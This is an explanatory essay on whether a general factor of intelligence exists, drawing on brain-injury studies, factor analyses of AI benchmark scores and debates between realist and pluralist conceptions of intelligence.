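A general factor describes how people differ and gives little information about what they have in common. Suppose a taxi company's cars have identical engines but different tyres. Cars with better tyres will brake, corner and climb icy hills better, so a statistician could extract a tyre factor from their test results. The analysis wouldn't detect the engine, although no car could move without it.

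In the same way, if everybody had an equally good mechanism for learning from examples, it would contribute nothing to *g*, however important it was. A general factor could also come from something that isn't a mental ability. Poor nutrition in childhood, for instance, might slightly harm many separate mechanisms and so lower many scores together.

Van der Maas and colleagues similarly note that psychologists could know exactly how people solve arithmetic problems without knowing why some people solve them better than others, and that the reverse is also possible. *Psychometric Network Analysis of the Hungarian WAIS*, a study of a widely used intelligence test, points out that the theory of general intelligence involves interpreting a statistic about a group as something inside each person. For the same reason, *g* can't explain why people learn so much more than chimpanzees.

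### Evidence from brain injuries

Brain injuries provide better evidence about mechanisms because researchers can see which abilities suffer when a particular region is damaged. In *Graph lesion-deficit mapping of fluid intelligence* (2022), Cipolotti, Ruffle and colleagues studied 227 patients with damage to one side of the brain, mostly from tumours or strokes, and 165 healthy people. They used 12 puzzles from Raven's Advanced Progressive Matrices to measure fluid intelligence, the ability to solve unfamiliar problems without relying on knowledge. In each puzzle, a person picks the missing piece of a pattern of shapes.

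| Group | People | Average correct out of 12 |
|---|---|---|
| Healthy | 165 | 8.67 |
| Damage to the left frontal lobe | 69 | 7.71 |
| Damage to the right frontal lobe | 77 | 6.49 |
| Damage elsewhere on the left | 39 | 8.00 |
| Damage elsewhere on the right | 42 | 8.14 |

When the researchers adjusted for age and estimated ability before the illness, only the patients with frontal damage did clearly worse than healthy people. These patients also did worse at listing words that begin with a given letter and at suppressing the obvious ending to a sentence. They named objects normally, but this is weak evidence that the damage spared language, because the study had excluded patients with marked language problems.

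An influential theory locates fluid intelligence in the *multiple-demand network*, a set of mainly frontal and parietal regions that become active during many kinds of difficult task. Cipolotti and colleagues found that neither the presence nor the extent of damage to this network predicted patients' scores. However, 153 of the 176 patients with brain scans had some damage there, which left only 23 without any for comparison. An earlier study of 80 patients found that those with more damage to the network did worse. Cipolotti and colleagues accept that their result doesn't rule out the theory.

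A larger study, *Cognition disconnected* (Sozer, Griffis and colleagues, August 2026), reached a different conclusion about location. It calculated a general factor from the scores of 473 patients with brain damage on up to 23 tests. Low general scores were associated mainly with damage to the left side of the brain, especially around where the temporal, parietal and occipital lobes meet, and to the fibres connecting left frontal and temporal regions.

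Cipolotti and colleagues used one kind of puzzle, whereas Sozer and colleagues combined tests of language, memory, speed and spatial ability. Language usually depends more on the left side of the brain, and most tests require people to understand instructions, so problems with language may explain part of the result. Sozer and colleagues note that about half their tests were visual, but they do not settle whether language contributed. Damage to a major junction of fibres might also disrupt several separate abilities, which would lower the general score even if no general ability exists.

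Sozer and colleagues also calculated scores for specific abilities with and without the general factor. Removing the general factor made the brain maps for different abilities overlap less. For example, poor verbal memory was then associated mainly with damage to the inner part of the left temporal lobe, a region long known to be important for forming memories. Some reduction was expected, because the method makes each specific ability statistically unrelated to the general factor.

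Two of their patients who did badly on spatial tests illustrate the distinction. One, with damage on the right side, had average general ability but poor spatial ability. The other, with damage on the left, showed no specific spatial problem once the researchers allowed for low general ability. A low spatial score can therefore have a specific cause in one person and a broader one in another.

The best evidence for a specialised system comes from language. *Causal Contributions of the Domain-General (Multiple Demand) and the Language-Selective Brain Networks* (MacGregor, Gilbert and colleagues, 2022) reviews research on a network of left frontal and temporal regions that responds to speech and writing but not to music, mathematical expressions or computer code. Damage to this network impairs language but leaves other kinds of thinking intact.

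MacGregor and colleagues then tested 19 people with old brain injuries. People with more damage to the multiple-demand network needed a clearer recording to recognise half the words in distorted speech. Damage to the language network had no such effect, but it made people less able to adjust to a word's less common meaning after hearing the word used that way. A drop in general ability would not produce this pattern. The sample is small, so the result needs repeating, but it agrees with the many earlier cases of selective language loss.

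These studies are evidence for a system that helps with many demanding tasks, alongside specialised systems for abilities such as language. They differ on where the widely used system is, and it may consist of several processes, as Conway and Kovacs propose. No task relies on it alone. A spatial puzzle, for example, requires spatial skills as well as attention.

### Correlated benchmarks

Researchers can treat AI models like people taking an intelligence test, with each benchmark as one part of the test. The research organisation Epoch AI compared how the same models ranked on 17 benchmarks and found a median correlation of 0.73 between benchmarks. The median was 0.79 for benchmarks in the same category, such as two programming tests, and still 0.68 for benchmarks in different categories, such as mathematics and programming. Epoch uses this agreement to justify the Epoch Capabilities Index,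 which combines many benchmarks into a single score for each model.

Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh (2026), in *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities*, analysed the scores of 156 models on ten benchmarks. One factor accounted for 75% of the variation, far more than *g* does in people, and every benchmark had a loading above 0.76 on it.

In Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, the first dimension captured only about half the variation. That analysis used a different method and a wider range of benchmarks, and it filled gaps in the data with estimates from similar models. The second dimension was much smaller and barely distinguishable from chance. Models that scored high on it were good at using computers to complete long tasks but relatively weak at vision and advanced mathematics. The top five were all versions of Anthropic's Claude, so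 Epoch called the dimension "Claudiness".

Epoch describes two worlds that could produce such data. In the "deep" world, one underlying ability determines how well a model does on all sorts of tasks, so improving it improves everything. In the "contingent" world, a model has many separate abilities, and developers work on each of them because customers want them all. Either way, models that are good at one thing will tend to be good at others.

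Epoch takes Claudiness as slight evidence for the contingent world, because Anthropic's focus on programming and computer use had not made its models exceptional at advanced mathematics. Those models date from 2024 and 2025, and a later Claude model has since found the core algorithm in Anthropic's refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis. This doesn't settle the matter, because Anthropic may have worked harder on mathematics or Claude may have become more capable in general.

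### Newer models improve at everything

Age creates a similar problem in tests of children. In a group aged four to sixteen, children with bigger feet will be better at arithmetic, but only because they are older. Newer AI models tend to be larger and trained on better data with better methods, so they beat older ones at almost everything. One of Epoch's benchmarks includes models from GPT-2 XL (2019) to Claude Opus 4.5 (2025). Models that far apart would rank in the same order on almost any two tests.

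To allow for this, researchers can predict each model's score from its release date and then analyse how far the actual scores are above or below the predictions. Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, did this for 19 models on five benchmarks of knowledge, mathematics, programming and science. Zhu (2026), in *One Capability or Many?*, did it for 96 model configurations on 12 benchmarks. A configuration is a model at a particular setting, such as high or low reasoning effort.

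| Study | Share of the first dimension | Share after allowing for release date |
|---|---|---|
| Krakauer | 90% of all variation | 77% |
| Zhu | 74.5% of the variation that benchmarks have in common | 59.6% |

The first dimension remained large in both studies, but Zhu's estimate of the drop is so uncertain that the data are compatible with no drop. Model size has a similar effect. Zhu cites a study by Ryan Kearns in which allowing for size reduced the average correlation between benchmarks from 0.64 to 0.48.

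If newer models do better because they have a better general ability to reason, adjusting for release date removes part of what the researchers want to measure, so the adjusted figures aren't necessarily more accurate than the original ones. They can show that models of the same age still differ in a general way, but not whether the progress over time came from one ability or many.

Krakauer also argues that the general factor has started to weaken. On four benchmarks, it accounted for 92% of the variation among models released from March 2023 to March 2024, but only 64% among those released from September 2024 onward, when companies introduced models trained to reason at length. The second figure comes from just four models, so it is very weak evidence of a decline.

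Krakauer finds signs of specialisation under the general factor too. After he removed it from the five-benchmark data, most of the correlations became negative, with an average of −0.24. But arithmetic alone would produce almost the same average, about −0.25. When five benchmarks have nearly equal loadings, what remains of a model's five scores must add up to about zero, so an above-average remainder on one benchmark means below-average remainders on others. The two pairs that stayed positively correlated are more informative: advanced mathematics with difficult science questions, and simpler mathematics with programming.

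Zhu tested whether "economic" benchmarks, which imitate paid work and tasks that require tools, measure something different from other benchmarks. The economic benchmarks did not form a separate factor. Zhu then predicted each economic score from the other 11 benchmarks. A model's average score on those 11 accounted for about 77% of the variation. Three factors calculated from the same benchmarks accounted for about 81%, and they also predicted most of the non-economic benchmarks better than the average did.

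The improvement is small, and it disappeared when Zhu used prediction methods based on decision trees, although these were less accurate overall. A single score therefore captures most of the differences between current models, but it probably misses some real ones.

### People and models on the same scale

The single scale works much less well when it includes people. Most people do almost perfectly on some benchmarks of abstract puzzles, such as ARC-AGI, in which they infer a rule from a few coloured grids. On graduate-level multiple-choice science questions, people without the right training do no better than guessing. Many AI models do well on the science questions but poorly on the puzzles. If people rank above a model on one test and below it on the other, a single score for each can't reproduce both results.

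Researchers who added people to an index like Epoch's in the summer of 2026 therefore used four dimensions. They estimated that the best models had overtaken human experts in scientific knowledge. On one set of science questions, for example, where guessing would give 25%, the best model got 95% right, compared with 81% for experts in the relevant subject and 22% for skilled people from other fields. The researchers also estimated that the best models roughly matched skilled generalists at long computer tasks, and that on abstract puzzles they had probably passed the average person but not the experts.

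These estimates are rough. Only 6% of the possible combinations of test-taker and benchmark had a score, and in four of ten runs the analysis placed people differently, with the best models still below the average person on puzzles. Stronger models have come out since. The basic finding is more reliable because it depends only on people and models doing well on different tests.

Haznitrama and colleagues found similar differences within individual tests. In one, the player searches boxes for hidden tokens and has to avoid boxes that can't contain one. Eleven people averaged 0.90 out of 1 from memory and 0.98 when they could see their earlier moves, so most of their errors came from forgetting. The ten models, most of them from 2025, could always see the earlier moves, but several had trouble using what they were shown and scored close to zero on the harder version with pictures. GPT-5's score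 rose from 0.63 to 0.99 when the researchers added a written description of the same boxes.

The models can have both a large general factor and this uneven ability. If all models are relatively bad at pictures, that weakness does little to distinguish one model from another, so it barely affects the factor. The weakness shows up only when the models are compared with something else, as with the identical engines in the taxis.

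### Two readings of the same scores

Oldenburg, Dhar and Søgaard (2025), in *Realist and Pluralist Conceptions of Intelligence and Their Implications on AI Research*, argue that researchers often disagree about such results because they start from different ideas of intelligence. *Realists* think it is a single, universal capacity, so that people, animals and machines can in principle be compared on it. *Pluralists* think there are many capacities, each tied to a particular kind of creature and environment, and that no common measure does them justice. The two camps interpret the same findings differently:

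| Finding | Realist reading | Pluralist reading |
|---|---|---|
| People's test scores correlate | *g* is a real mental capacity | *g* is a useful summary |
| Larger models do better on many benchmarks | Models are approaching general intelligence | Developers have optimised models for the benchmarks |
| Models fail at tasks people find easy | Engineers have yet to supply a missing part | Models work in a fundamentally different way |

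Desert ants find their way home by keeping track of how far they have walked and in which direction. This works well on open sand but would work poorly in a forest, where landmarks are more useful. A realist can say that ants and people solve the same problem, planning a route, in different ways. A pluralist replies that "planning a route" is a human description, and that the ant is solving a problem of its own.

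Realist and pluralist views of intelligence both have difficulties. Legg and Hutter's measure of universal intelligence, which Oldenburg and colleagues classify as realist, depends on the choice of reference machine, so it doesn't give one universal ranking. Pluralists risk calling every successful adaptation intelligent, and Oldenburg and colleagues acknowledge that calling something intelligent would then explain nothing.

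Many researchers hold views between those of the two camps. The evidence from brain injuries fits an intermediate view, because people can have an attention system used in many tasks even if no single process constitutes intelligence in every creature. Someone can also find a single score useful for choosing between AI models without believing it measures one ability.

The disagreement is partly about facts as well as definitions. In Epoch's "deep" world, training a model in one field should usually improve it in others, whereas in the "contingent" world each improvement needs its own work. The transfer experiments gave mixed results, which fit neither extreme. Epoch suggests testing models on something so unusual that no developer has prepared for it, and checking whether the scores still follow the general dimension. But outsiders don't know what the models were trained on, so they can't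 be sure which tests are unusual.
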